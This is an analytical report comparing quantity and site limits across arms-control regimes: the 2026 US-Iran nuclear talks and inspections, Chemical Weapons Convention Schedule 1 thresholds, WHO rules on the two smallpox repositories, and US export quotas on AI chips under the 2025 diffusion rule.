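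The parties disagreed about inspections within days. Vice President JD Vance announced that Iran had agreed to let the IAEA return, but Iranian officials denied it, according to Defense One's *If Iran accepts new inspections, can the US even make them work?* (2026). Iranian state broadcaster Press TV's *Iran to continue IAEA cooperation under existing framework, SNSC decision* (2026) reports that Iran's spokesman said cooperation would continue under the existing framework, with no new commitments.

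A clash over shipping ended the truce before the nuclear talks settled anything. On 8 July American forces struck Iran, reportedly in response to an attack on a commercial ship in the Strait of Hormuz. Trump suspended the ceasefire the same day, and Iran began striking American facilities in six neighbouring countries. Trend's *Iran stresses NPT members’ right to peaceful nuclear energy* dates the memorandum's entry into force to 19 June, so it had lasted less than three weeks.

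### The mediators' plans of autumn 2026

Qatar and Pakistan then proposed a plan in October under which Iran would receive the interest on about $6 billion of its frozen funds in exchange for allowing a confidential IAEA visit to its nuclear sites. Antena 3's *Compromis-surpriză între SUA și Iran* cites sources close to the mediation who said both sides had responded favourably, though neither had announced a deal.

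A larger Qatari plan followed in early November. On the first day, the United States would lift its naval blockade and release some Iranian funds, and Iran would admit inspectors to the bombed sites. Iran would reopen the strait on the second day, and talks about its enriched uranium would come afterwards. But the two sides disagreed on the order of the steps. An official quoted in the Associated Press's *Iran is reviewing proposals focusing on Tehran’s nuclear program, officials say* (2026) said Iran still refused nuclear talks until Washington accepted several core conditions. Reuters' *Iran sent nuclear proposal to the US via Qatar* (2026) reports that Iran had seven such demands, while Washington insisted on including nuclear issues from the start.

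On 9 November the Saudi channel Al Arabiya reported that the United States had accepted a Pakistani-Qatari plan for enrichment inside Iran at up to 3.67 per cent. Iran would dilute its 60 per cent uranium, perhaps with another country's help, and receive $6 billion to $9 billion of its frozen funds. Inspectors would return, but the report did not specify what they could do. Weiss says only that the United States agreed, whereas i24NEWS's *تقرير*, citing the same channel, says Tehran agreed as well. The plan had not produced a deal by 5 December, when Qatar's prime minister acknowledged the talks were deadlocked. A day earlier, according to Mediafax's *Războiul a făcut Iranul „mai puternic”, a afirmat ministrul de externe*, Trump had said the United States was no longer seeking an agreement.

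### Guterres's suggestion and the missing ceiling

António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, proposed a similar bargain in the last weeks of his term. The National's *US decision to attack Iran a 'clear miscalculation', says Guterres* (2026) reports that on 1 December he urged Washington to let Iran keep some enrichment capacity in exchange for free navigation. He repeated the proposal in Doha on 5 December and said that the Non-Proliferation Treaty entitled countries to enrich uranium for civilian use up to a set level. Digi24's *Iranul ar putea redeschide strâmtoarea Ormuz* quotes him putting the limit at 3.75 per cent, while Yeni Şafak's *Guterres says Iran impasse likely to last, price 'extremely high'* reports the figure in his earlier remarks as 3.7 per cent.

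The treaty contains no such limit. It recognises a right to peaceful nuclear energy, consistent with the duty not to acquire nuclear weapons, but does not mention enrichment or any percentage. The 3.67 per cent figure comes from the 2015 deal. Iran's mission in Vienna replied on 6 December that neither the treaty nor any other binding instrument sets a 3 per cent ceiling, according to Press TV's *Iran mission rejects arbitrary caps on ‘inalienable’ right to enrichment* (2026). Separately, Britain, France and Germany maintain that older Security Council resolutions ordering Iran to suspend enrichment altogether came back into force in September 2025, which Iran rejects.

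The treaty does not cap enrichment at 3.75 per cent, so Iran can present any ceiling as a concession and ask for something in return. If the treaty did set that cap, Iran would give up nothing by accepting it.

### Zero enrichment or a small programme

American officials have argued for zero enrichment mainly on the grounds that Iran does not need to enrich. Because Iran can buy reactor fuel or receive it free, they see its insistence on enrichment as a sign of other intentions. FDD also argues for zero enrichment, because Iran could raise its enrichment level at will. Germany has also demanded that Iran stop enriching. The Times of Israel's *Iran rejects demand to halt uranium enrichment, criticizes IAEA for ‘nontechnical speculation’* reports Iran's reply that its right to enrich was not Germany's or France's to grant.

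A ban would also be easier to verify, because a permitted plant would give Iran a lawful reason to make rotors, train operators and process uranium, all of which a secret plant would need too.

The Arms Control Association's *Pragmatic Nuclear Priorities for Renewed U.S.-Iran Talks*, written before the February attack, argues that Iran will not renounce enrichment and that an effective deal does not require this. The association proposes freezing enrichment for several years. It thought Iran might accept a freeze because the strikes of June 2025 had probably destroyed the country's known enrichment capacity. Iran could later enrich in strictly limited amounts, perhaps tied to its progress in building reactors. That condition would remove the main weakness of the Geneva offer, because Iran could not use planned reactors to justify present capacity. The association prefers a multinational arrangement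 that would guarantee fuel and prevent the technology from being used in a weapons programme.

For the first 15 or 20 years, these positions are closer than they sound. A freeze of that length would give the United States zero enrichment without requiring Iran to renounce its claimed right to enrich uranium. The disagreement is about what happens afterwards. Supporters of zero enrichment fear that Iran would then legally expand its programme, as critics of the 2015 deal feared, while supporters of a small programme doubt that Iran would sign, or keep, an agreement with no prospect of enrichment.

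### Rebuilding a baseline after inspections lapse

Inspectors would have to establish what Iran still has before they could verify either a ban or a ceiling. In 2025, the gap in the IAEA's records already covered centrifuges, rotors and ore. By July 2026 it extended to all of Iran's declared nuclear facilities, a UN official told the Security Council (Güldoğan, 2026, *UN calls for 'good-faith' talks to secure lasting resolution*). The agency can only establish a new baseline and try to explain the differences from the old one.

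Accounting for the uranium is more straightforward. Iran would report how much it has and where, and inspectors would compare its report with the IAEA's estimates for 13 June 2025. Matthew Sharp, a nuclear policy researcher at MIT, warned in Defense One that shortfalls would be hard to interpret if some uranium were buried under bombed buildings. Inspectors might be unable to tell whether missing uranium had been lost or diverted.

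Centrifuges are harder to trace because Iran could have made more than it installed at Natanz and Fordow. Davenport told reporters in June that there was a "real risk" that Iran had moved some to a site unknown to the IAEA. One hidden cascade of 174 IR-6s, at 5 SWU a year each, could in theory turn about 44 kg of the 60 per cent uranium, a tenth of the stock, into 25 kg at 90 per cent in a little over three weeks. A 3.67 per cent ceiling at a declared plant would not prevent this, so accounting for the old stock and the missing centrifuges is more urgent than choosing between 3 and 4 per cent.

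The Arms Control Association's *The Trump Administration Must Prioritize Verification in Iran Talks* says that Iran's basic safeguards agreement covers nuclear material but does not give inspectors enough access to track centrifuges outside enrichment plants. They would need the Additional Protocol, which would let them visit centrifuge workshops and sites that handle ore concentrate. The association thinks ratification is unlikely and would accept provisional application, as under the 2015 deal, with deadlines for Iran's declarations and answers. It suggests that inspectors start counting centrifuges early.

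Inspectors also need to hear about new plants before Iran finishes them. Under Modified Code 3.1, a state must give the IAEA design information as soon as it decides to build a nuclear facility. The older rule required this only six months before nuclear material arrived. Iran says it suspended the newer rule in 2021, but the IAEA says Iran cannot do so unilaterally. The dispute matters at Isfahan, where inspectors do not know the status of a new enrichment site. In November Iran dismissed the agency's remarks about a possible plant there as "nontechnical speculation".

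Inspectors' access in Iran remains limited. Iran's foreign ministry said in November that inspectors had recently visited the Bushehr power station, according to Shorouk News' *طهران*, but that Iran could not apply safeguards in the usual way under present conditions, which it blamed on the American and Israeli attacks. Lack of money also constrains inspections. The IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, told its board in June that member states owed €250 million in overdue contributions, and that without payment by mid-August the agency could not pay its staff or fund key operations. The Arms Control Association wants the United States to cover the extra cost of inspections in Iran.

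The association also recommends diluting the 60 per cent enriched uranium to below 5 per cent inside Iran, under IAEA supervision. Iran could then store it as powder, sell it, or keep ownership while an international fuel bank in Kazakhstan held it. If part of the stock remained unaccounted for, the association recommends tighter surveillance of the known centrifuges or giving Iran less time to admit inspectors to other sites.

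## Small permitted quantities under the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. Its 193 member states fund the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which checks compliance. By July 2023 the eight states that had declared stockpiles had disposed of more than 70,000 tonnes of chemical agents, according to the OPCW (2025). They held back just under three tonnes for purposes the treaty permits. Medical researchers need nerve agents to develop antidotes, for example, and armies need them to test masks and detectors.

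### Limits on the most dangerous agents

The Convention lists chemicals in three schedules. Schedule 1 has the strictest rules and covers chemicals with little or no peaceful use, such as the nerve agents sarin and VX and the toxins ricin and saxitoxin. Chemicals in Schedules 2 and 3 have more commercial uses, and factories make some of them in bulk.

The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* reproduces the rules for Schedule 1 chemicals. A state may make, acquire, keep or use them only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, where "protective" means defending against toxic chemicals. The state must limit the types and amounts to what these purposes justify. It may never hold more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total, or acquire more than one tonne in a year. Without the annual limit, a state could make many tonnes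 a year by using up each batch before making the next.

Within that total, the rules for production depend on the amount and the purpose.

| Place of production | Purpose | Limit | OPCW declarations and inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any laboratory | Research, medical or pharmaceutical | Under 100 g a year each | No |
| Approved research sites | Research, medical or pharmaceutical | 10 kg a year each | Yes |
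| One approved protective site | Protective | 10 kg a year | Yes |
| One "single small-scale facility" | Any of the four | The state's one-tonne total | Yes |

A state may make more than 10 kg a year only at its single small-scale facility. Each reaction vessel there may hold at most 100 litres, and the vessels larger than 5 litres may hold at most 500 litres in total. The operator may not set up the production lines to run continuously. Because these rules restrict the plant as well as its output, they limit how fast a state could build up a stock if it broke the treaty, much as the cap on centrifuges did in Iran.

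### One laboratory moving through the tiers

A hypothetical university laboratory that studies treatments for nerve-agent poisoning makes 60 g of an agent in its first year. It sends no declaration to the OPCW and receives no inspectors, though its own government may still regulate the work. Britain's national authority, for instance, handles licensing as well as declarations and inspections, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*.

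The laboratory then wants to send 1 g to a colleague abroad. The exemption for small producers does not cover transfers, so both governments must notify the OPCW at least 30 days before the shipment. The colleague must work in a member state and may not pass the sample on to a third country. Both governments also report the shipment's quantity, recipient and purpose in their annual declarations.

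Next, the laboratory plans to make 2 kg a year, starting on 1 July 2027. Its government must approve the site and send the OPCW its location and a technical description by 2 January, 180 days before production starts. The government and the OPCW must also agree on detailed inspection procedures before then. From then on, the government reports each autumn what the laboratory expects to make in the coming year, when and why. Each spring it reports what the laboratory made, used and shipped in the past year, the most it held at any time, and what remained at the end. Inspectors check that the site makes only the declared chemicals, that the amounts fit the declared purpose, and that nobody has diverted any.

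Suppose the army now asks the laboratory to make 5 g of the same agent to test protective suits. The laboratory must refuse, even though it may make 2 kg for medical research, because only the protective site and the small-scale facility may produce agents for protective work. Either of them could make and supply the 5 g. The rule is probably this strict because defensive research often takes place in military laboratories and can look very similar to weapons development.

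If the medical project later needs 12 kg a year, production has to move to the small-scale facility. Even there, the cap on the state's total holdings may limit production. If the state already holds 995 kg of Schedule 1 chemicals, it can add only 5 kg until it uses some up.

### Declarations and inspections in practice

Twenty-four states had a total of 28 declared Schedule 1 facilities at the end of 2024. The OPCW inspected 11 of them that year. At that rate, inspectors would visit each facility about every two and a half years on average, although the OPCW chooses sites by risk and visits some more often. The 2024 inspections took about 21 inspector-days each, compared with about eight at ordinary chemical plants.

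Schedule 1 inspections are a small part of the OPCW's work in industry. The OPCW carried out 241 industrial inspections a year from 2015 to 2019, but only 80 in 2021, during the pandemic. It did 200 in both 2024 and 2025, and plans 210 for 2026 and 241 for 2027. In the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026), Fernando Arias, then Director-General, warned that worsening security, rising travel costs and restrictions in some countries might prevent it from completing the 2026 plan.

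States mostly declare their Schedule 1 activities on time. The OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) lists 24 states that declared planned Schedule 1 activities for 2026, of which three (Belgium, Finland and Serbia) filed late. Transfers are also easy to check, because the sender and the recipient report separately. Both sides reported all but one of the 29 Schedule 1 transfers declared for 2023, but the two sides' reports disagreed on 567 of the 807 larger transfers of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals that year. Restricting the most dangerous chemicals to a few sites and shipments makes the records far more reliable.

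However, accurate records at declared sites do not reveal a hidden programme. Syria joined the Convention in 2013 and declared its chemical weapons, but by the end of 2024 it had amended that declaration 20 times. The amendments added a production plant, four research sites and work on six further agents. In March 2026, 19 of the 26 problems the OPCW had raised about Syria's declarations were unresolved, and more than 100 places might have been involved in the programme. Syria's new government, which took power in December 2024, has let inspectors visit suspected sites.

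A member state that suspects another of hiding weapons can request a "challenge inspection", but no state requested one in 2024.

### The general purpose criterion

Under Article II of the Convention, any toxic chemical counts as a chemical weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and has it in types and amounts that fit that purpose. This rule, known as the general purpose criterion, applies whether or not a chemical appears in a schedule. The permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine, protection and law enforcement. Schedule 1 chemicals are also subject to the narrower list of four purposes.

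Without the general purpose criterion, the quantity limits would leave large gaps. A laboratory that made 50 g of VX for a murder would be below every production threshold. Armies used chlorine as a weapon in the First World War, but no schedule lists it because industry uses vast amounts of it. The schedules also cannot list a poison that chemists have not invented yet. The criterion covers all three cases, so the quantity limits never make it legal to have a chemical weapon.

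A recent case involves epibatidine, a toxin first found in a South American frog. In February 2026 Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden announced that they had found epibatidine in samples from the body of Alexei Navalny, the Russian opposition leader who died in 2024, and concluded that it had poisoned him. Chemists have made epibatidine in laboratories since the 1990s. They hoped it would lead to new painkillers, but gave up because an effective dose was too close to a dangerous one. It is not in any of the convention's schedules, although Arias says it is more toxic than VX. He told the five governments that using any toxic chemical to kill or harm people makes it a chemical weapon, whether it comes from an animal or a laboratory.

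The Convention allows police to use tear gas for riot control but prohibits its use as a method of warfare. By the end of 2024, 137 states had declared possessing riot control agents. They do not have to accept regular inspections of these stocks, and Arias acknowledged in the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Thirtieth Session of the Conference* (2025) that the OPCW therefore cannot verify that states use them only for riot control. Laboratories did confirm that samples Ukraine had collected near the front line contained CS, a common tear gas. Russia and Ukraine accuse each other of using such chemicals.

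Inspectors can weigh a stock or measure a reaction vessel, but they have to infer what somebody intends to do with the contents. An amount much larger than the stated purpose requires is good evidence of a breach. When the amount is small, the clearest evidence may come only after an attack. The Convention therefore needs both the schedules, which give inspectors quantities to check, and the general purpose criterion, which makes it illegal to evade those checks by choosing another poison or a smaller amount.

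### Novichok agents and the 2019 additions

Soviet chemists developed the nerve agents known as Novichoks during the Cold War, but the convention's original schedules did not include them. In March 2018 somebody used one in Salisbury, England. The attack led to the death of Dawn Sturgess and, according to the British government, endangered thousands of people. Britain blames Russian operatives, but Russia denies responsibility.

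Using the agent as a weapon was already illegal under the general purpose criterion, but the Schedule 1 rules on declarations and inspections did not apply to it. A defence laboratory could make several kilograms for protective research without reporting this as Schedule 1 production, but would have had to declare even a gram of VX made for the same purpose.

Canada, the Netherlands and the United States proposed an addition to Schedule 1, and Russia made its own proposals. The member states approved additions from both sides on 27 November 2019. These were the first changes to the schedules since the Convention took effect, and they applied from 7 June 2020, more than two years after the attack.

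The Convention did not specify what should happen to laboratories already working with a newly listed chemical. The OPCW's *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020) allowed them to continue. A state that wanted an undeclared laboratory to continue this work in 2021 had to declare the laboratory by 2 October 2020. The state's first report on past work, due the following March, had to cover only the period since 7 June, so the new rules did not require laboratories to account for what they had made before then.

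Listing a chemical also does not stop someone willing to break the treaty. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, which Britain delivered in November 2026, says that Navalny was poisoned with a Novichok-type agent in 2020 and that Russia is the gravest threat to the Convention. TASS's *Russia says OPCW smear campaign against it has no basis* reports that Russia's representative told the same meeting the campaign against his country was "absolutely groundless".

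Russia is not among the 24 states that declared Schedule 1 activities for 2026, so the OPCW has no declared Schedule 1 facility to inspect there. Germany is not among the 24 either. Absence from the list proves nothing by itself, because a state whose laboratories all stay below the 100 g threshold has no such facilities to declare.

### Burdens on researchers and the danger of small amounts

Much of the burden on legitimate researchers is delay. A team that wants to make more than 100 g has to plan at least six months ahead, and a team that needs a sample from abroad usually has to wait 30 days, even for a few milligrams. Member states have relaxed the 30-day rule once, for saxitoxin, which causes paralytic shellfish poisoning and has diagnostic uses. The OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention* dates the change to 31 October 1999. Since then, a government sending 5 mg or less for medical or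 diagnostic purposes has been able to wait until the moment of transfer to give notice.

There is also paperwork, both for the Schedule 1 sites and for others. The UK government's *Annual Report for 2024 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2025) lists academic organisations, industry and government as sources of data for Britain's declarations. Britain collects data on Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals in any amount.

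In return, researchers get only a weak guarantee of access. According to UK government guidance (2016), each member state has the right to make, acquire and use toxic chemicals for permitted purposes. Because this right belongs to states rather than scientists, a government may refuse to approve a laboratory, and the Schedule 1 rules name no supplier of last resort like the one Iran had for its research reactor. The 100 g exemption is probably worth more to a small medical laboratory than this guarantee, because it lets the laboratory make what it needs without OPCW approval.

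That exemption is also the easiest part of the system to criticise. Estimates of a lethal dose of VX on the skin are around 10 mg, so 99 g contains nearly 10,000 such doses. An attacker would waste most of it, and an army could do little with it, but a murderer or terrorist could do a great deal of harm. The limit also applies to each laboratory separately, and it covers production but not storage. Eleven laboratories making 95 g each would produce over a kilogram a year without declaring any of it. One laboratory making 90 g a year could have 900 g after ten years if it used none. It would struggle to justify that stock by its research, but OPCW inspectors would not routinely ask it to.

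Lowering the threshold would cover many more medical laboratories, and the OPCW is already struggling to complete its planned inspections. It would also do little to stop a secret producer, who would not file a declaration at any threshold. National licensing and police work are better suited to finding such people, but in November 2025, 62 member states still had incomplete legislation to implement the Convention, or none at all.

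Arias warned that month that scientific progress now allowed people to develop and make toxic chemicals without any OPCW verification, and he asked member states to treat this as a priority. He gave the example of fentanyl, a powerful opioid that has become faster, easier and cheaper to make, and called this a threat to the verification system. Britain wants substantial reform of verification at the Convention's next review conference, in 2028. Whatever threshold the members choose, a laboratory with 90 g of a nerve agent will have no more than that until it makes or receives another batch, because nerve agents, unlike viruses, do not multiply.

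## Smallpox virus research at two inspected laboratories

Smallpox killed an estimated 300 million people in the twentieth century, according to *6 forgotten smallpox samples have been found in a US lab* (Asher, 2026). The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977, and the World Health Assembly, the decision-making body of the World Health Organization (WHO), declared the disease eradicated in 1980. Variola, the virus that causes it, survives in freezers at two government laboratories: one at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta, and VECTOR, a Russian state research centre near Novosibirsk.

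Limiting the weight of virus a laboratory may hold would achieve little, because the laboratory can grow more from a trace and infected people can spread it. In a population without immunity, each case led to three to six others on average, according to WHO's *The Independent Advisory Group on Public Health Implications of Synthetic Biology Technology* (2015). Even at three per case, one infection leads to 243 new ones in the fifth round of transmission. WHO therefore restricts where people may hold the virus, what research they may do with it, and how much of its DNA anyone else may have.

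### From many laboratories to two

The last known outbreak of smallpox, in Britain in 1978, came from a laboratory accident. By the mid-1980s WHO had consolidated all known stocks at two centres, one in the United States and one in the Soviet Union.

The known stocks may not be the only ones. In 2014, staff at a government laboratory in Maryland found six forgotten vials of freeze-dried variola from the 1950s, and tests showed that some still contained live virus. If vials could go unnoticed for decades in a country that helped to run the scheme, other countries may have some too. WHO's advisers acknowledged in 2015 that they knew little about possible hidden stocks.

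### Limits on sites, projects and DNA

WHO's rules on variola DNA, as it set them out in 2008, create something close to free, inspected and prohibited tiers.

| Material or work | Who may have it or do it | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| DNA fragments of up to 500 base pairs, for use in diagnostic kits | Identified laboratories | Free exchange, within the 20 per cent limit |
| Longer fragments | Laboratories with WHO's permission | At most 20 per cent of the genome at any one time, with annual reports |
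| Live virus | CDC and VECTOR | WHO's permission for the research, and regular inspections |
| Genetic engineering of variola, or making live virus from DNA | Nobody | Prohibited |

The variola genome has about 186,000 base pairs, the paired chemical units of DNA, so the 20 per cent limit is roughly 37,000. Bare variola DNA is not infectious. The limit is a proxy for the ability to make the virus, and it lets scientists study individual genes without holding close to a full set. Because the limit applies to each laboratory separately, several laboratories could together hold far more than 20 per cent. To discourage pooling, WHO forbids recipients to pass the DNA on without its authorisation.

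WHO revised these rules in January 2016. WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2016) says scientists must now also ask permission before expressing a variola gene (getting a cell to make the protein the gene encodes).

The rules are recommendations, and WHO cannot punish anyone who ignores them. In 2015, its advisers thought that probably no member state had passed laws based on them, and that many laboratory workers might not know they existed. A WHO expert committee has since urged governments to write the rules into national biosafety regulations.

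### How WHO approves research

That committee, the Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research, has overseen all work with the live virus since 1999. It has members from every WHO region and reports to the Assembly each year, according to WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)*. A scientific subcommittee reviews the proposals that CDC and VECTOR submit. A 2002 Assembly resolution, reproduced in WHO's *Smallpox eradication*, requires approved research to be aimed at specific results, limited in time and periodically reviewed.

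The committee has limited projects by purpose, with no maximum number. In 2013 it decided to approve new projects only if they were on antiviral drugs. It later accepted a wider programme, which for 2020 to 2023 included sequencing more of the stored virus and developing diagnostic tests, according to WHO slides. In October 2023 the committee assessed 12 new and continuing proposals.

Scientists elsewhere have no right to work with live virus. They can ask for fragments of its DNA, and the Assembly has told WHO to make the results and benefits of the research available to all member states. Unlike Iran's fuel supply guarantee or the right to make small amounts of nerve agent, this promises access to the products of the research instead of the material. WHO has struggled to keep even that promise. After an international outbreak of mpox, a related disease, began in 2022, the committee noted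 that countries had not had fair access to vaccines and treatments developed for smallpox.

Concentrating the work also leaves few people with experience of the virus. In 2015, CDC had five staff working with it, and VECTOR had only a few people trained to do so. Some of WHO's advisers wondered that year whether letting more laboratories work with the virus might spread expertise and so reduce the risk of an outbreak. The committee decided in 2016 that two sites were enough, and that other laboratories could learn to diagnose smallpox without live virus.

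### Biosafety inspections

WHO sent its first inspection teams in October 1999 and February 2000. Since 2007 the Assembly has required a visit to each site every two years. WHO's *Variola virus repository safety inspections* explains that independent experts usually inspect a laboratory after it has shut down and been decontaminated for annual maintenance, so that they can enter areas that are otherwise hard to reach. The experts follow a European standard covering 16 aspects of laboratory safety, review records and question staff. In 2014 and 2015, staff from each repository also observed the other's inspection. WHO publishes the reports after removing sensitive details.

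The actual intervals have been longer than two years. WHO's *Biosafety inspection reports* show eight visits to CDC and seven to VECTOR between March 2009 and May 2026, or about one every two and a half years at each site. WHO did not inspect VECTOR between February 2019 and October 2023, a gap of more than four and a half years that included the COVID-19 pandemic.

Between inspections, WHO depends on what the laboratories report. *One of the CDC's repository freezers for variola virus smallpox collection*, a copy of a committee report, describes a freezer failure at CDC in 2021, between the 2019 and 2022 inspections. CDC disclosed the failure to WHO. At the time, CDC's collection contained 360 isolates, or samples of virus from separate sources.

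The inspectors grade the problems they find, and the most serious grade calls for immediate correction. They found no problems that serious at CDC in 2017, but WHO asked for a plan within 30 days to deal with lesser ones and stressed that CDC remained responsible for safety. These safety audits cover two known buildings and provide good evidence about locks, air filters and training. Unlike the nuclear inspectors in Iran, the teams have no mandate to look for undeclared sites.

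When President Trump announced in January 2025 that the United States would leave WHO, health experts feared that the withdrawal would end outside oversight of the American smallpox stock and make other governments suspect a weapons programme. *Trump's W.H.O. Exit Throws Smallpox Defenses Into Upheaval* (2025) quotes Thomas Frieden, a former CDC director, as saying "we need to open ourselves up to inspection". The United States completed its withdrawal on 22 January 2026, but CDC still admitted WHO's inspectors that April. WHO (2026) reports that the inspectors found nothing needing immediate correction and asked for a follow-up plan.

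The future of project approval is less clear. According to The Independent's *US completes withdrawal from World Health Organization*, the United States has stopped official participation in WHO's committees and technical working groups. CDC could still accept the committee's decisions voluntarily, but the US government is no longer a member of WHO.

### Vaccines, drugs and diagnostics

The research programme has contributed to vaccines, drugs and diagnostic tests. A report by WHO's Director-General (2024) lists MVA-BN, a vaccine made from a weakened virus that does not multiply in people. Regulators have approved it against smallpox and mpox. VECTOR developed another vaccine under the committee's oversight, and Russia approved it in 2022. The drugs include tecovirimat, which regulators have approved for smallpox, and NIOCH-14, which Russia approved in 2022. Work on diagnostic tests also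 helped during the mpox outbreak, when WHO supplied countries with test kits.

How well the drugs would work against smallpox is uncertain because nobody has the disease, so researchers cannot run a clinical trial. They have to rely on laboratory and animal experiments and on experience with related diseases. Dagens' *Smallpox eradication left an immunity gap, scientists warn* reports that an international trial found tecovirimat was safe but did not help mpox patients recover faster, and that a separate study in the Democratic Republic of the Congo had similar results. Some mpox patients who took tecovirimat for a long time, particularly those with weak immune systems, developed resistant infections. NIOCH-14 works in a similar way, so resistance to one drug might make the other less effective.

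### Whether to destroy the stocks

WHO's experts recommended destroying the virus after eradication, and in 1996 the Assembly scheduled its destruction for 1999. WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2001) records that in 1999 the Assembly allowed the laboratories to keep their stocks until 2002 at the latest. In 2002 it extended this "temporary" retention without a deadline, saying that it would set a new date for destruction once the research allowed a consensus. In its most recent decision, in 2024, the Assembly endorsed keeping the virus for further research. It plans to review the matter in 2029 or sooner.

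Those who want the stocks destroyed argue that they pose a continuing risk of accident or theft, and that the research justifying them should have ended. Asher cites a 2010 review for WHO that found no essential public health purpose for keeping them. People's Health Movement and two other groups told WHO's executive board, in their *Statement on Agenda Item 10.2 (D)*, that the number of projects should have been falling towards zero by 2011 but was growing. Scientists already have the genome sequences of many isolates, and manufacturers make smallpox vaccines from vaccinia, a related virus. D. A. Henderson, who led WHO's eradication campaign, favoured destruction. Several of WHO's advisers said in 2015 that if governments would not destroy variola, they would never destroy any dangerous pathogen.

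The main argument for keeping the virus is that research is unfinished. The advisory committee concluded in October 2023 that scientists still needed live virus, above all to develop more drugs, because doctors might have to combine several in an outbreak. It added that immunity is declining as vaccinated generations age, and that existing treatments might not contain a more infectious or deadlier relative of smallpox. Supporters also argue that destroying the official stocks would leave any hidden ones untouched.

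The hidden stocks are a good reason to keep vaccines and tests ready, but they justify keeping live variola only if that preparation requires it. Geoffrey Smith, who then chaired the advisory committee, said in 2015 that laboratories could use related viruses to train staff to respond to an outbreak. Related viruses are less reliable for testing drugs, because a drug that works on one may fail against variola. Much of the scientific dispute is therefore about how many more drugs the world needs, and whether regulators and doctors would trust one that nobody had tested on variola.

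### When the virus can be remade from information

Scientists published the first full variola genome in 1993, and by 2015 more than 45 were public. In June 2015 WHO's advisers concluded that laboratories could now recreate the virus with synthetic DNA, so destroying the two collections would no longer be irreversible.

Work on a related virus soon strengthened that conclusion. In March 2017 the American company Tonix announced that a Canadian scientist had synthesised horsepox virus as part of a project to develop a safer smallpox vaccine. Koblentz (2017), in *The De Novo Synthesis of Horsepox Virus*, called this the first synthesis from scratch of an orthopoxvirus, the group that also includes variola, and argued that it brought the return of smallpox a step closer. The experiment showed that scientists could obtain a virus of this kind without a stored sample, although horsepox does not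 cause smallpox and the work broke no limit on variola stocks.

Experts differ on how many people could do the same with variola. The horsepox work required advanced training and specialised facilities, but WHO's advisers thought that many laboratories around the world, including some with poor regulation, already had the necessary expertise, and they expected costs to fall. According to WHO, the advisory committee saw another sign of this trend in 2021, when it noted that scientists in one country had rebuilt the COVID-19 virus from its published sequence before the first reported case there.

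The ability to synthesise the virus weakens both the case for destroying the remaining stocks and the case for keeping them. Destruction would achieve less because somebody could make the virus again, and retention is less necessary because governments could in principle recreate it in an emergency. CDC and VECTOR told WHO's advisers, however, that the rules forbid this and that they could not recreate isolates they had never sequenced. Hammond's *Smallpox*, published by the Third World Network in 2014, reported concern among opponents of retention that the United States was emphasising synthetic biology to justify keeping and expanding the research. WHO's own experts confirmed the following year that the technical change was real, whatever the US motive.

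Capping the number of sites works only while people can't get the restricted material elsewhere. Once people can recreate the virus from genetic information, somebody could produce it elsewhere even if the two laboratories pass every inspection. The same problem arises when developers can copy an AI system's capabilities. Inspectors might not be able to trace the source afterwards because, as WHO's advisers noted, nobody could distinguish a recreated virus from a natural one if their genomes were identical.

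The two-site rule still reduces the number of places where an accident could release variola, but preventing deliberate re-creation requires controls on DNA. In 2015 a WHO working group suggested giving guidance on screening orders to companies that sell synthetic DNA, but warned that it would not stop people who did not know about the guidance or chose to ignore it.

If the laboratories' controls fail, the breach may go unnoticed until someone falls ill. Symptoms take 7 to 17 days to appear, and few doctors working today have seen the disease. In January 2024, WHO held 2.7 million doses of smallpox vaccine in Switzerland, and four countries had pledged about 28 million more.

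## National quotas for AI chips in United States export rules

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the United States adopted a tiered cap on how many advanced AI chips most countries could import. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses sensitive exports, set the cap in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI diffusion rule. The United States withdrew the cap four months later, before companies had to comply.

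Since October 2022, American companies have generally needed a licence to sell the most advanced chips to China. The bureau found that some Chinese companies got around this requirement by buying through subsidiaries in other countries. It also wanted the largest clusters of chips, which developers need to train the most advanced models, to stay in the United States and allied countries. The diffusion rule therefore required a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world, with exceptions for allies, small orders and approved companies. It also covered many foreign-made chips, because their makers use American technology. Unlike the agreements on uranium and nerve agents, the rule was one government's decision about other countries, and it did not limit the United States' own computing power.

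### Measuring chips by total processing performance

The export rules rate a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An Nvidia H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or 15,824. It is about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, but those have half as many bits, so the score hardly changes. The diffusion rule covered chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, and some less powerful chips with densely packed circuits.

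A quota measured in total processing performance (TPP) does not loosen as chips improve, because a chip with twice the TPP uses twice as much of the quota. But TPP does not measure memory. Nvidia's H200 has about the same TPP as the H100 but much faster memory, which makes it better at running large models. A country that bought H200s instead of H100s would have received more useful hardware for the same share of its quota.

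### Three groups of countries

The rule placed 18 allies, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan, in the most favoured group. Companies based there could generally buy chips for use in those countries without a licence or a national ceiling, once they certified that they would follow conditions on resale and use. China, Russia, Iran and other countries under American arms embargoes were in the least favoured group, for which the bureau would normally refuse a licence. Most of the world, including India, Israel and Poland, was in between.

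Each country in the middle group had a quota of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, equal to about 49,900 H100s at 15,824 TPP each. The bureau would normally approve applications until a country reached its quota and then refuse them. A government could double its country's quota by giving the United States suitable security assurances.

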